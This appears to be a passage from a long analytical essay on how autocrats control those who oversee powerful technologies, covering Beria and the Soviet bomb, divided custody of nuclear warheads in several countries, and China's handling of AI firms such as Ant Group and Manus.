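Holloway tells the rest of the story in The New York Review of Books (1990). In April 1946 Stalin sent Kapitsa a short, friendly note that mentioned a possible meeting. The note alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin replied: "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A state commission had just reported favorably on Kapitsa's latest oxygen equipment. The government then ordered the commission to review all his work on oxygen and added members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as scientific opponents. The second report was damning, and in August 1946 Kapitsa lost the oxygen agency and his institute.

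But he survived, and did experiments at his country house. He later also lost a university post, apparently for missing a celebration of Stalin's seventieth birthday. In July 1953, after Beria's arrest, he wrote to the new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, to ask for his old position. By 1955 he was running his institute again.

Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to the plan of copying the Americans, and thought there was a quicker and cheaper way. Kozhevnikov suspects that he really wanted to run the project himself. Kapitsa had complained that he felt responsible for all of it but had "no power to do things my way", and had proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature. His letters do not support the belief, which many people came to hold, that he had refused on principle to build nuclear weapons. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, still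 wrote in a passage of his memoirs printed in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals* that Kapitsa had made a mistake by refusing military work.

That proposal would have given scientists a veto over the police, and it was probably the closest any of them came to asking for independent power. Stalin took away Kapitsa's positions but left him alive and apparently kept reading his letters, which now dealt mostly with Kapitsa's own research and his oxygen method. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have spared Kapitsa to show Beria who was in charge.

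### "We can always shoot them later"

Stalin is supposed to have told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because "we can always shoot them later". This is the best-known remark about Stalin and his physicists, and it concerns a conference planned for March 1949. In August 1948 a conference of agricultural scientists had condemned genetics, with Stalin's backing, and ended the careers of many biologists. Party-minded physicists at the universities then planned a similar conference, at which they hoped to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as Western idealism. The organizers kept postponing it and finally dropped it.

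Lyons repeats the remark as fact, but Baxter (2009) writes only that Stalin "allegedly" said it. Baxter's article, *We can always shoot them later*, is a review of *Stalin and the Soviet science wars*, an archival study by the historian Ethan Pollock. Pollock used the remark as a chapter title, which has helped to keep it in circulation, but according to Baxter the records Pollock studied give no explicit reason for the cancellation. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, used to tell a different version, in which Beria asked Kurchatov about purging the two theories and Kurchatov replied that the bomb was based on them. In another version, Kurchatov warns Stalin directly.

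The remark is therefore hearsay and can't serve as evidence of Stalin's intentions. There is much better evidence for the protection it describes. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, shows with extensive material that physicists used their value to the bomb project to fend off ideological attacks in the 1940s and 1950s. The physicist Lev Landau joked that the atomic bomb first proved a defensive weapon when it protected Jewish physicists in the project, who kept their posts when Stalin's last purge turned on Jewish doctors.

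### The overseer becomes the rival

While Stalin lived, Beria's power had limits. Beria gave up the NKVD in January 1946, although Kozhevnikov notes that he left men loyal to him in charge of the police. Stalin himself signed the most important decisions on the bomb, including the February 1950 decrees that launched full-scale work on the hydrogen bomb.

Stalin died on March 5, 1953. Beria became a deputy prime minister and took back the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which now included the secret police. He also continued to chair the Special Committee, so he controlled both the police and the bomb program, and he no longer had Stalin above him. Khrushchev and other leaders feared that he would use the police to seize full power. On June 26 they had army officers arrest him at a meeting in the Kremlin. They could not rely on the police, which he controlled, and the army disliked him.

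In July the Communist Party's Central Committee met to hear the case against Beria. Malenkov told the committee that Beria had decided to test the hydrogen bomb without informing the party leadership or the government. Avraamy Zavenyagin, a former NKVD general and one of the project's senior managers, said that his staff had drafted a government decision on the test for Malenkov to sign as prime minister. He said that Beria crossed out Malenkov's name, saying it was not needed, and signed the draft himself.

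The speakers were justifying an arrest they had already made, and Beria was not there to answer, so their testimony does not prove that he was planning a coup. He may have been running the project as he always had, without noticing or caring that the rules had changed. But the complaint shows that he alarmed his colleagues by acting, four months after Stalin's death, as if he now had the final say on the bomb, which everyone knew had been Stalin's.

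Beria's position probably depended more on the police than on the bomb. An untested hydrogen device in Kazakhstan would have been useless in a struggle for the Kremlin, and custody of finished warheads is a separate problem. But the atomic project gave Beria authority over a large part of Soviet industry, a claim on foreign intelligence, and a reason to keep his work secret from his colleagues. A ruler who gives an overseer all this to control the experts makes the overseer much more dangerous than the experts were.

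On the day of Beria's arrest, the new leaders abolished the Special Committee and moved the program into a new ministry with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building. Its minister was Vyacheslav Malyshev, an engineer and industrial manager who had chaired the panel that condemned Kapitsa's oxygen work. According to Bukharin, the program began to resemble the rest of the Soviet arms industry, and purges reduced the number of police officers in it. The work did not suffer noticeably. The scientists tested Sakharov's design on August 12, less than seven weeks after the arrest, and it exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT. A court convicted Beria of treason, and he was shot in December.

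Nazi Germany offers a partial parallel. The German army developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, but Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, the Nazi Party's police and military organization, wanted control of it. Early in 1944 he invited the program's technical director, Wernher von Braun, to work with him instead of the army. Von Braun declined, and in March Himmler's secret police arrested him, accusing him, among other things, of caring more about spaceships than weapons. His superiors got him released after about two weeks by insisting that the program could not continue without him. On July 20, 1944, army officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power, using the headquarters of the home-based Replacement Army. Hitler gave Himmler command of that army, which included the rocket program, and Himmler put an SS general, Hans Kammler, in charge of the V-2.

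This transfer is much more clearly connected to coup-proofing than Beria's appointment, because it followed a coup attempt and took the program away from the organization at the center of the plot. But Himmler had wanted the rockets before the plot, so the transfer was partly the result of his ambition. He also proved disloyal, though for reasons unrelated to the rockets. In April 1945 he tried to negotiate a surrender with the Western Allies behind Hitler's back, and Hitler dismissed him from all his offices.

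Saddam Hussein put a relative in charge of Iraq's weapons programs, a method Quinlivan calls special loyalties. Hussein Kamel, his cousin and son-in-law, had a background in the security services and by the late 1980s controlled the state's military industries, including its missile, chemical, biological and nuclear work. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both Saddam's daughters, and talked to United Nations weapons inspectors there. Saddam's government, afraid of what he would tell them, led the inspectors to a large store of weapons documents on a farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

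Kamel could not have taken over Iraq with what he knew about centrifuges, but he could use it to do Saddam serious damage. These three cases were picked because the overseer fell out with the leadership, so they cannot show how often this happens. Marshal Nie Rongzhen supervised China's bomb program for Mao Zedong and never became a serious rival. Still, the three cases suggest that family ties and years of service are weak guarantees of loyalty once one person controls both the experts and the means of watching them.

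### Whether fear ruins the science

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that dictators tend to wreck their own weapons programs. He notes that all seven countries that began a dedicated nuclear weapons project before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about seventeen years. The technology had become easier to get, so the later projects must have done worse for some other reason.

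Hymans blames management. Scientists do their best work when they can follow the standards of their profession, which means criticizing each other, admitting problems and choosing methods on technical grounds. Many of the later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, whose rulers governed through personal favor and threats. Such rulers interfere in technical decisions, set impossible deadlines and promote people who flatter them. The scientists respond by hiding failures or competing for the ruler's attention, and the work slows down.

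Iraq is his main example. Saddam's police arrested Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's most important nuclear physicist, after he protested a colleague's arrest, and held him for about twenty months before putting him to work on a bomb. Kamel later pressed the scientists with threats and unrealistic timetables. When the Gulf War interrupted the program in 1991, after about a decade of work, Iraq still lacked enough enriched uranium for a single weapon. Fear probably contributed, but Iraq also had far less industry and far fewer physicists than the countries that had succeeded, and the war cut the work short.

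The Soviet project seems to contradict Hymans directly. A feared police chief ran it in a ruined country, and it produced a bomb in four years, about as long as the American project had taken. American forecasts had ranged from two years to twenty years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the news shocked nearly everyone. Espionage explains some of the speed, because the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, but it doesn't explain all of it. Khariton's group had to check everything that Fuchs had sent, and Holloway found no sign that spies contributed to the hydrogen bomb design that Sakharov produced while Beria was in charge.

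Beria threatened the scientists and spied on them, but he mostly left the physics alone. Peierls writes that Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy throughout. The authorities even tolerated political conversation at Sarov that would have been dangerous elsewhere. Vizgin's Russian essay on the ethics of nuclear scientists, *Этос ученого-ядерщика*, quotes the memoirs of Viktor Adamsky, a theorist who worked there with Sakharov. A senior ministry official had told Adamsky that he often had to explain to party headquarters that nuclear physicists must be free to say what they thought, or they would forget how to think about science too. Many of the physicists also wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb because they believed an American monopoly was dangerous, so Beria did not have to frighten them into working.

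Distrust did cause delays. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Beria suspected a trick. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced an American one the following January. Kurchatov missed his first target date for the atomic bomb, 1947, by two years, although technical trouble with the reactor and uranium enrichment explains much of that delay.

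Hymans's argument therefore holds up better as a claim about meddling than about fear. Beria could terrorize his scientists without ruining their work as long as he let them decide how to do it. This version is harder to test, because people may infer from any success that the scientists had enough freedom. But some evidence of Beria's restraint doesn't depend on the project's success, such as his decision to leave Altshuler in his laboratory.

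## Who holds the nuclear warheads

After Beria's scientists built the bomb, Soviet leaders had to decide who would hold the finished weapons. The army would have to fire them, but holding them would also give it the most destructive weapons in the country. Several governments have dealt with this problem by dividing custody. One body keeps the warhead, the part that explodes, and another keeps the missile or aircraft that carries it, so neither can launch a nuclear strike alone.

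South Africa under apartheid went further with its six bombs. It stored the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults, away from the aircraft. To get a complete bomb, the president had to send simultaneous orders to the ministers of defense and energy affairs, who passed codes down parallel chains of command that included the armed forces, the atomic energy corporation and the state arms company.

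Dividing custody of nuclear warheads looks a lot like counterbalancing, and a ruler who fears a coup has an obvious reason to do it. But a government might also divide custody to prevent accidents or theft, or to make sure no general can start a nuclear war.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons the "always/never" problem. The weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise, whether by accident or because an officer acts without orders. Measures that help with one usually make the other harder.

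Suppose, for illustration, that a single custodian has a 2 percent chance of misusing a weapon and a 95 percent chance of carrying out a proper order in time. If two independent custodians must both act, the chance of misuse falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, but the chance that they carry out a proper order in time also falls, to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If instead the two would probably join the same plot, most of the improvement in safety disappears, but the loss of readiness remains.

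Readiness depends mostly on how quickly a crew can fire. A missile crew that has to wait for a train to bring the warhead cannot fire in the few minutes before an enemy missile lands. The enemy could also bomb the depots first, or kill the few people authorized to release the warheads.

Coded locks reduce the risk of giving soldiers warheads, because soldiers can hold a complete weapon without being able to use it. The United States developed modern versions after a congressional committee found in 1960 that one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was guarding American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to the case studies in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). These locks also give power to whoever has the code.

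### The Soviet system

The CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, a field report with information up to mid-1961, describes how a warhead was supposed to reach a missile:

1. The KGB, the successor to Beria's secret police, guarded the depots. The Defense Ministry's artillery directorate maintained the warheads inside them. The army kept the missiles somewhere else.
2. The Communist Party's Central Committee authorized the release of warheads. It informed the defense minister, who passed the order to the missile commander.
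3. The KGB took the warheads directly to the missile unit, in special railroad cars or by air, in camouflaged containers.
4. Technicians attached the warheads to the missiles at a forward assembly point.

Even a general commanding a front had no nuclear weapons at his disposal until the Central Committee acted, according to a single source whose information the CIA had not evaluated. The source could not say where the weapons depots were.

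If he was right, army officers planning a coup would have needed the KGB's help to get a warhead. The KGB also ran informers in the armed forces, so it was a natural choice for leaders who worried about their generals. This arrangement is better evidence of coup-proofing than most of what the secret police did to the scientists. But the same procedure would also have stopped a front commander from starting a nuclear war on his own, and the rule about the Central Committee seems to have more to do with that.

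The Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate later did this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate*, last updated in 2000, traces the organization to a merger after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, so it is unclear how the directorate and the KGB shared the work around 1961. By 2000 the directorate ran the central depots and had its own units for transporting and protecting warheads. Its main worry was that criminals or terrorists might steal a warhead in transit.

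Separate groups still kept the warheads and operated the missiles, but both groups now worked for the same minister. This arrangement is a reasonable way to prevent theft or an unauthorized launch, but it would do little to protect a ruler from a disloyal defense minister.

The procedure for launching missiles fits the coup-proofing explanation even less well. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet system could not transmit a launch order until it received a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network. In a first strike there would be no such signal, so the staff at the central command post would have had to generate one by hand on orders from both the supreme commander and the defense minister. This let the military leadership stop a ruler from starting a nuclear war alone.

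Other experts describe the Russian system differently. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each have a communications briefcase for nuclear orders. Sokolski and Tertrais report that some people think all three must agree to a launch, but most informed sources believe any one of them can order it. The president lacks sole control over a launch in both versions, which is odd if the system's main purpose is to protect him from the generals.

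### China, Pakistan and India

Since it began producing nuclear warheads, China has kept them apart from its missiles. From 1964 to 1979, an organization called 22 Base held the warheads and reported to a defense science commission. The Second Artillery, which operated the missiles, had no control over the warheads in peacetime. In 1979 the leadership placed 22 Base under the Second Artillery but kept warhead storage separate from missile operations.

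Mark Stokes, who wrote the case study on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, describes a central storage complex in tunnels under Taibai Mountain, in inland Shaanxi province. The complex has its own security battalion, video monitoring and fingerprint checks. The Central Military Commission, a party body, controls the stockpile directly, without going through the general staff. At the storage sites, a political commissar oversees the warheads and releases them only on orders from the party's top leaders.

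All this suits a party that wants to keep the army obedient, but it also fits China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans only to retaliate doesn't need to release its warheads quickly, so China gives up less by locking them away than a country that expects to strike first.

In Pakistan, the army is the most likely source of a coup and also holds the nuclear warheads. Shortly before General Musharraf overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in October 1999, an Islamabad newspaper reported that the prime minister had final authority over a nuclear launch. Todd Sechser, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out in Defense News' *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) that without coded locks this authority was "merely symbolic". The army was united in 1999, and the coup was bloodless. Sechser warned that if a future coup split the army,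 the factions would probably fight over the warheads.

Since 2000 a National Command Authority has managed Pakistan's arsenal. The prime minister officially chairs it, but the military-led Strategic Plans Division is in charge in practice. Pakistan stores the nuclear cores separately from the detonators, and the warheads separately from the missiles. Analysts think the parts are no more than ten kilometers apart, and perhaps at the same site. The weapons have locks with twelve-digit codes, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them. Musharraf put the arrangement into law in 2007, partly to stop domestic competitors from weakening the army's hold on the weapons. The arrangement therefore keeps the weapons from the army's rival, the elected government.

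India is the clearest case of a government that kept warheads from soldiers because it distrusted them. Until at least the mid-2000s, the civilian atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a defense research organization held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, said in an interview for Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that civilian leaders feared access to the bomb would give the military an unacceptable means of challenging them at home. Prakash disliked the exclusion of the armed forces, so he may have exaggerated the distrust, but another retired admiral, Verghese Koithara, also describes civilians keeping the military at arm's length. India is a democracy that has never had a military coup, but its politicians evidently thought the possibility was worth guarding against.

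Chemical weapons are a partial parallel. Syria under Bashar al-Asad reportedly gave its stockpile to Unit 450, a special organization whose officers were mostly Alawites. This would be an example of what Quinlivan calls special loyalties. Saddam Hussein was at least as afraid of coups, but he appears to have authorized subordinates in advance to use chemical weapons if an enemy attack cut off or killed the leadership. He apparently accepted the risk of trusting his own officers to ensure retaliation.

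### Whether fear of coups explains custody

Civilians held nearly all American nuclear weapons until the 1950s, although nobody in Washington was seriously worried about a coup. A 1946 law gave the weapons to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2012) gives several reasons. The early bombs were dangerous, secret and hard to maintain, and scientists doubted that soldiers could manage them. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, thought the military was far too eager to use them, and he also wanted to protect his new agency's independence. Some supporters of the law feared that a military nuclear program would bypass democracy by giving generals too much influence over policy.

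We can therefore infer little about a government's motives from divided custody. Countries that are safe from coups also differ widely in how they control their warheads. British submarine commanders can fire their missiles without a code from London, and until 1998 the Royal Air Force had bombs that its crews armed by turning a bicycle-lock key.

A better test is to compare many countries and see whether threatened governments keep tighter control of their weapons. Arceneaux (2019) argues in *Beyond the Rubicon* that every government must give soldiers usable weapons at some point if it ever means to fire them. Some governments do this in peacetime ("delegative control"), some early in a crisis ("conditional control") and some only late in a crisis ("assertive control").

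Arceneaux first asks whether the country has a nearby enemy with much stronger non-nuclear forces. Such an enemy could quickly overrun the country, so the government wants officers to be able to use nuclear weapons early. Internal threats have the opposite effect because they give leaders a reason to keep a source of power away from rivals, hold on to a symbol of authority, and protect the weapons from theft. If neither threat exists, Arceneaux expects the outcome to depend on how far the armed forces run their own affairs.

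| Stronger enemy nearby | Serious domestic threat | When soldiers get usable weapons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | In peacetime | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Early in a crisis | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Late in a crisis | South Africa |
| No | No, and the military is independent | In peacetime | Britain |
| No | No, and civilians control the military closely | Late in a crisis | India |

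These rules fit nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea, where information is scarce. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there are five combinations and only ten cases, and Arceneaux already knew roughly how most of the countries behaved. The category of domestic threats includes armed rebellion and mass protest as well as coups. South Africa's white government had much more to fear from an uprising than from its own officers, so its tight controls are weak evidence about coup-proofing.

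Pakistan has had four military takeovers, and its leaders keep nuclear weapons under central control in peacetime. But they plan to distribute the weapons early in a crisis because they fear India's larger army. Rulers who fear both a coup and an invasion may therefore control their weapons less tightly than coup-proofing theory would suggest.

Nuclear weapons might also help with coup-proofing, because a ruler who depends less on the army for defense can more safely distrust it. Arceneaux cites research by Brown, Fariss and McMahon suggesting that a ruler with a small, centrally controlled nuclear force can deter foreign enemies while keeping the regular army weak and disorganized.

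The evidence suggests that most governments divided custody mainly to control the start of a war and to prevent accidents and theft. Distrust of the army seems to have made the arrangements stricter in India and probably in China and the Soviet Union.

### What happened to the weapons in four crises

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals seized power in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A nuclear device was due to be tested at Reggan, in the Sahara about 1,000 miles to the south. General Maurice Challe, one of the plotters, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him not to set it off. "Keep it for us, it will always be useful," Challe said, according to a physicist who worked on the French bomb. De Gaulle, however, wanted the test brought forward.

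In Bruno Tertrais's account in Sokolski and Tertrais, Thiry hesitated for about a day. Some of the troops at the site sympathized with the plotters, and the civilian engineers urged him to go ahead with the test. A heavily guarded convoy set off empty for the test tower while an engineer carried the core of the device there in his small Citroën. Thiry detonated the device at 6:05 on the morning of April 25, about four hours after the plotters had given up. It produced roughly a tenth of the expected yield, probably because the team had hurried and the weather was bad.

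Tertrais doubts that the plotters could have captured the device, though people often tell this story as a narrow escape, because they needed their few reliable regiments to hold the coastal cities. They could not have used it as a weapon either, because the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower. De Gaulle's aides recalled that he brought the test forward to show that he was still in charge. Its remote location and unfinished state protected the device better than the chain of command did, since the base took orders from Paris but depended on Algiers for supplies and some of its security. Challe's call shows that a plotter may want a nuclear weapon he cannot use, presumably to bargain with or to show that he has taken over.

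**China, 1966–69.** Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution set radical Red Guards against officials and then against parts of the army, and soon reached the nuclear program. In September 1966, engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions. In October, the newly formed Second Artillery fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas to a target in Xinjiang, where it exploded as planned. Some people thought nobody had authorized the test.

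In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen had the group stopped. The military commander in Xinjiang then threatened to take over the nuclear test site if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards. In February, troops recaptured a newspaper building in Qinghai's capital from radicals and killed 169 civilians. Premier Zhou Enlai put the province under martial law and had the army take control of its nuclear weapons factory.

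By 1969 the officers in charge of the warheads had begun moving the central store to Taibai, farther from the factory and its factions. Stokes thinks the unrest may have been one reason for the move. He also cites a 1958 survey that had identified Taibai as a possible site, and the leadership's fear in 1969 of a Soviet attack, against which the mountain offered better protection. 22 Base was separate from the missile force before the Cultural Revolution began, so the crisis can't explain why China divided custody, although it may explain why the division has lasted.

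Of the four cases, this one still best supports the coup-proofing explanation, because Mao had a specific general to worry about. In October 1969, Defense Minister Lin Biao put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious. Mao had relied on the army to restore order and now had to wonder whether Lin could use it against him. Stokes suggests that the thought of Lin taking control of the nuclear weapons may have disturbed Mao, but there is no evidence that Lin tried.

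In August 1991, plotters held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut him off from the nuclear command system. They included the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. By then Yazov's ministry had both the missiles and the warheads. The older arrangement, which split them between the military and the KGB, would not have helped Gorbachev either, because the heads of both were in the plot. Dividing custody protects a ruler only if the two custodians are unlikely to betray him together.

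During the August 1991 Soviet coup, the commander of the strategic missile forces, Yuri Maksimov, ordered mobile missiles back to their bases. Some accounts say he did this to keep them out of the plotters' hands. The analyst Peter Pry argues that he did it to supervise the crews more closely while the plotters had the nuclear forces on alert. Sokolski and Tertrais note the disagreement but don't settle it. If the first explanation is right, the choices of a few commanders mattered more than the custody rules.

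On June 23 and 24, 2023, the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had paid and armed, mutinied. It seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column toward Moscow. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, later said that some of its fighters had gone to Voronezh-45, a nuclear depot, to look for small warheads, and that only the closed doors of the warhead store had stopped them. He offered no proof, and Ukraine was at war with Russia. The US government said it had seen no sign that any nuclear weapons were at risk. If Budanov was right, central storage kept the warheads from the mutineers. If he was wrong, they drove through the region without trying to seize any, perhaps because they wanted to replace the army's leaders and a warhead would not have helped much.

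### Why custody was practical

The American case best shows what divided custody depends on, because divided custody largely ended there. In 1947 the United States had enough nuclear material for 13 bombs and would have needed weeks to use any of them, so there was little military disadvantage in leaving them with civilians. Wellerstein describes how this changed in many small steps. In 1950 President Truman let the military have 90 bombs without their cores for training. In 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam. By 1959 President Eisenhower had given the military full control of all the weapons stationed away from the central stockpile, including the most powerful ones. The total number of weapons grew from about 1,000 in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1961, and by then the military had 90 percent of them.

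The Soviet Union now had the bomb too, so American commanders wanted weapons they could use at once. Engineers were also sealing the cores inside the bombs, which left nothing for a second custodian to hold. Wellerstein adds that they could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had still been a priority.

Custody of warheads was practical while there were few of them, their parts could be stored separately, and nobody expected to use them often or at short notice. AI software in constant use does not meet these conditions, because its operators can make any number of copies and it does no work while it is kept off the computers that run it.

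## AI companies and their founders as rival power centers

Rulers cannot keep AI software locked away while it is in use, so they have to control it through the people who build and operate it. Most of these people work for companies, some of which have founders with wealth, a public following and views of their own.

An autocrat who fears that an AI company could become a rival power center at home would likely break up the firm, place overseers inside it and keep its founder from becoming too popular. A ruler who mainly fears that technology will leak abroad has little reason to do any of this. That ruler would likely stop engineers from leaving and block sales to foreigners, while letting the firm grow as big as it can at home.

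### Jack Ma and Ant Group

In 2020 Jack Ma was probably the most famous businessman in China. He had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. On October 24 he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on November 2. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

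Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of the votes would fall from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Nobody imprisoned him and he remained very rich, but he lost control of the company. Hafez al-Asad had dealt with his brother's Defense Companies in a similar way.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders saw Ma's companies as a political danger. In April 2020, posts about an Alibaba executive's private life vanished from Weibo, a social network in which Alibaba owned a large stake. The internet regulator later punished Weibo for interfering with online discussion. Officials had reason to worry if a private company could censor the public for its own benefit. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021, citing unnamed officials and advisers, that investigators had found hidden investors in Ant with ties to political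 families that might challenge Xi Jinping. One was Boyu Capital, an investment firm co-founded by a grandson of former leader Jiang Zemin. If the report is right, Ant's listing would have enriched some of Xi's possible opponents.

Regulators also had ordinary reasons to step in. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) of consumer loans, but its partner banks and other investors carried almost all the risk. Regulators in a democracy might also have objected to this arrangement, but perhaps would not have stepped in two days before the listing.

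The campaign soon spread well beyond Ma. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes antitrust investigations, a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba and the near-destruction of the private tutoring industry. Tutoring companies could not have threatened Xi's hold on power, so fear of rivals cannot explain the whole campaign. Regulators also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States in 2021. Didi held detailed records of where Chinese people traveled, so regulators seem to have feared a leak more than a rival.

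### Overseers inside the firm

During the same campaign, state bodies bought "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights. In April 2021 a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In January 2023 a fund linked to the same regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

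A director can see internal plans and object to them early, which a regulator cannot easily do. The method is also cheap and leaves the founder's managers to run the business. But the stakes were in subsidiaries that handled news and video, so their main purpose was probably to control what the public sees.

Communist Party cells are older and much more common. Party rules call for a cell wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law has long required firms to accommodate them. In many private companies the cell does little more than hold study sessions and recruit members, but it still gives the party a line of communication that bypasses management, much as informers do in an army.

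Golden shares and party cells are what one would expect from a ruler who fears powerful companies. They also extend to AI development, because ByteDance and Alibaba are among China's leading developers of AI models. A separate golden share in Alibaba's AI laboratory might therefore add little.

### The founders return

On February 17, 2025, Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and shook Ma's hand on camera. Four weeks earlier, on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, Liang had attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Liang's appearance on the evening news suggests that Xi was not trying to keep AI founders obscure.

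Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control over companies when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to encourage growth when they feel weak. The crackdown came when Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy was growing by 8.4 percent. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed how far China had fallen behind in language models. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year. Officials softened their draft rules on generative AI after objections from scholars and companies, including Baidu, which lobbied quietly.

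This account fits the dates well, but it was built around only four periods since 2017 and has had few tests. It also fits the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which rulers favor more competent subordinates when outside threats grow. Singer and Sheehan note that the two conditions have pulled in opposite directions since DeepSeek's success, because the leaders have regained confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remains weak. Their theory therefore gives no clear forecast for this latest period.

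### What China did to AI companies in 2025–26

The Chinese government has published some of its measures against AI companies. Others are known only from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff have to hand over their passports | Unnamed sources |
| April 27, 2026 | Government orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Official decision |
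| May 26, 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |
| July 1, 2026 | Regulation on outbound investment takes effect | Published rule |
| September 15, 2026 | Regulation on leaving and entering China takes effect | Published rule |
| September 22, 2026 | Internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot | Unnamed sources |
| September 28, 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |

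For the reports from unnamed sources, the date is when the news came out. The measures themselves may have started earlier.

### The sale of Manus

Manus develops AI agents. Its Chinese founders started it in Beijing, then moved the headquarters to Singapore and closed the Chinese operations. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it for more than $2 billion. The deal closed that month, and Meta had merged Manus into its own operations before the Chinese government intervened, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

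The commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would assess the deal (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*, 2026). In March the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese association that advises companies on export controls. Prior (2026) writes that the ban covered two founders, in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*.

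The official decision came on April 27. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports it in one sentence, which cites "laws and regulations" but gives no reason. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Kenneth Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American competitor. He thinks they also saw the company's move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation, and judged the company by where its engineers had done the work rather than by its address. The deal was probably the first foreign takeover of an AI company that China publicly prohibited under its 2021 investment rules.

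After the order, Manus said in August that it would become an independent company again, and by early September it had done so under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On October 8 its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the figure in Singapore dollars, lists Tencent, the Chinese internet company, among the investors.

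Rulers have long used exile to get rid of ambitious people, and a ruler who feared Manus's founders as domestic rivals could have let them leave, since they had already chosen to live abroad. Instead, the government kept them in China and returned their company to them, and investors then gave them half a billion dollars to expand it. One of the two lead investors was Boyu Capital, which reportedly helped to make Ant's listing look dangerous. Xi seems unlikely to have tolerated that if he saw Manus as a possible power base, although Jiang Zemin died in 2022 and his family may matter less now.

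The Manus case therefore fits fear of a leak very well but fear of a rival poorly. Some Chinese commentary played down the order's importance for other firms. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, stressed in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the deal was unusual and that international competition in AI had become "white-hot".

### Who may leave the country

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced the new exit regulation on July 31, 2026. Its stated aims include protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns tourists, visas and agencies that help people emigrate.

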